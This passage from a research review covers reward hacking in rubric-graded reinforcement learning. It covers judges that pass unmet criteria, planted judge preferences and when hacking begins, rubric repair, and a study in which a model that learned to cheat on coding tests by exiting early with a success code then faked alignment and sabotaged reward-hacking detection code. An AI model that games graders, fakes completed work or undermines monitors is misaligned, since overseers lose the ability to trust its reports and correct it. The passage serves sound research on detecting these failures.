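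In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) use the term "Vacuous Credit" for one kind of false pass, in which the judge passes a criterion although the required information or action is missing. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and one criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes the criterion.

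This was measured on 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 deleted the content that met the criterion and left the general statements. As a control, it deleted general statements and left the required content. The same judges then graded the edited answers.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without general statements |
|---|---|---|
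| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If GPT-5.5 sometimes failed to remove all of the required content, the first column overstates the problem. But the gap between the columns is only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini, so that judge's verdicts depended little on the content it was supposed to assess. Removing the content is similar to the test suggested earlier for replication judges, in which a researcher deletes a function's body and keeps its name.

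Fan and Yoon point out that correcting one such award can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, as in the two-attempt example, but they don't report how often this happens. Their remedy has the judge give three scores for each criterion, and the lowest one counts:

ρ = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the evidence backs it. The full method also rewrites and reweights criteria during training. With the small model Qwen3-4B, it raised the accuracy score on a set of hard medical questions to 13.0, versus 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, but each result comes from a single training run, so a difference that small could be chance.

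### A judge that passes unmet criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two ways that training on a rubric can go wrong. The judge may give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters, so that worse answers score higher even when the judge grades every criterion correctly.

To study the first, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers every 25 training steps, but these grades did not affect the reward.

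Their main measure covers only the criteria that the model has just begun to pass:

E(t) = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. E(t) is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel considers false. It is probably an underestimate, since J is 0 if even one panel member accepts the criterion.

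| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were false passes before training, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Verdicts that were false passes before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credit rejected by the panel, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit rejected by the panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

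A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is thus a poor guide to how much of a model's later improvement is real. The share could have risen because the number of false passes kept growing or because genuine improvements ran out, and the rewards show some of both. Under the weaker judge, the panel's score for medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising.

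The separate HealthBench questions showed the same pattern. With the weaker judge, the model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3, then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the stronger judge, it reached 31.9 and stayed near there. Larger models had the same problem. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share of false new credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had with 7 billion.

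The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. These proportions hardly changed during training or between the two judges, although the weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes. All three kinds of mistake could plausibly occur in replication tasks too. For example, a judge might pass an item that covers both training and evaluation when only the training code exists, or infer from a README that a run took place.

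A training team without an expensive panel could use another warning sign from the same paper. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no such warning.

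In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when its instructions included the criteria. That is about twice the highest score it reached through training under the weaker judge without seeing them. The model could already do much of what the rubrics required, so training partly had to teach it what to include.

### A rubric that omits what matters

For the second failure, a panel of three judges compared the medical model trained under the stronger judge with the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. A separate count without ties gives 86.3% and 82.2%, and the two methods chose opposite winners in 312 of its 432 pairs.

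The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02, and its answers became almost three times as long.

One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The paper treats this link as a correlation because it includes no training run with rebalanced rubrics.

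The size of the reversal also depends on the judges' instructions. When grading without a rubric, the judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. No human experts made the same comparison. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

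A stronger judge reduced both failures but didn't remove the second. In one comparison, the overall rating for medical answers fell by 2.26 points after training with the weaker judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one.

Most of PaperBench's items also give credit for things being present, and a submission loses no points for a false README. Training a model on that score would not discourage false claims, even if the judge ignored them all.

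### When hacking begins

In ordinary training it is hard to say when gaming starts, because nobody knows all of a judge's weaknesses in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the answer normally, and the other checks for an irrelevant feature:

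R = clean score + α · b

b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so the feature alone earned as much as the clean score above which the researchers counted an answer as successful.

Qwen3-4B was trained on general instructions (VerInstruct) and medical conversations (HealthBench), with four planted preferences for each: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

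The researchers defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the reward had moved far enough from the clean score and the feature was common enough among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. They also used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a successful answer has the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

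| Task and planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Six runs is a small sample, but the explanation makes sense. When a feature tends to appear in good answers, rewarding those answers makes the feature more common, even before the model has learned anything about the bonus. The same reasoning suggests that a model would learn to write stubs sooner if they appeared in otherwise strong submissions than if they appeared mainly in failed ones.

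Once hacking began, the planted feature generally spread quickly. The format on VerInstruct spread more slowly. The model could produce it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier but didn't make the format spread faster. Empty functions and confident README claims are very easy to write, so difficulty is unlikely to slow their spread.

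Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs without seeing the two judges' separate scores. Its best version's estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that read the log one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Comparing early and late attempts seems important, since self-praise in a single answer looks harmless.

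### Repairing the rubric before training

ProRubric, GEAR and Rubric Dropout, described earlier, change how the reward combines the items or which items count. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, change the items themselves before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for each question:

1. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy the rubric but has a serious fault.
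2. The judge grades it. If it gets full marks, a second model checks that the fault is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds bring no change. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric checks the location too.

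The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers. Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics from each of several methods, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It kept its lead when the scoring corrected for length and style, which they call indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. They didn't track false credit during training.

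For a replication rubric, the attacking model could submit a folder of stubs. RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if a bad answer gets full marks, which suits its short rubrics, which averaged between four and five criteria in one set of tests. But a replication rubric can have hundreds of items, and training can reinforce a stub submission that passes only some of them. A repair process would therefore have to count every falsely passed item as a successful attack.

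### From text answers to long tasks

All of these experiments trained models to write answers, not to run code for hours. Developers already train agents on rubrics, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* lists four such methods, including one that assigns criteria to each stage of a task. The GRPO arithmetic is the same for a repository as for an answer, but judges may pass bad repositories and bad answers at very different rates.

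Cost could make the problem worse. At $66 a submission, PaperBench's 2025 judge would cost more than $1,000 to grade one group of 16 attempts. That is a strong incentive to use a cheaper judge or skip the rerun, and in the medical and science experiments the cheaper judge gave the most false credit. Long tasks also have more places to hide a stub. But a grader can run code, which gives it evidence that a medical answer doesn't provide.

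Replica, the set of replication tasks mentioned earlier, comes closest to a direct test. Its developers report that their trained agent hardcoded outputs less readily than commercial models did, so training on rubric scores doesn't necessarily increase faking. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the training, or whether a weaker judge would have led to the same result.

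### Does learned gaming spread?

A model that learns to fake completed work might also behave worse elsewhere. The best-known evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments where cheating worked. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass, much as an agent might claim a result from a run that never finished.

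When the model learned to cheat, it also began to do things the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts improved its behaviour in chat-like tests, but problems remained in agent tasks.

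The same study shows what can happen but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and picked environments where they worked. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other behaviours. The researchers also didn't test whether giving partial credit for a stub, which is a milder offence than forcing a whole test suite to pass, has similar effects.

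CHERRL offers more modest evidence, about skill rather than conduct. The model that learned to praise itself on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted preference. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, fell from 10.3 to 8.5. But the models that learned to use particular words or blessing phrases scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the untrained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge may favor answers that use some of the same tricks.
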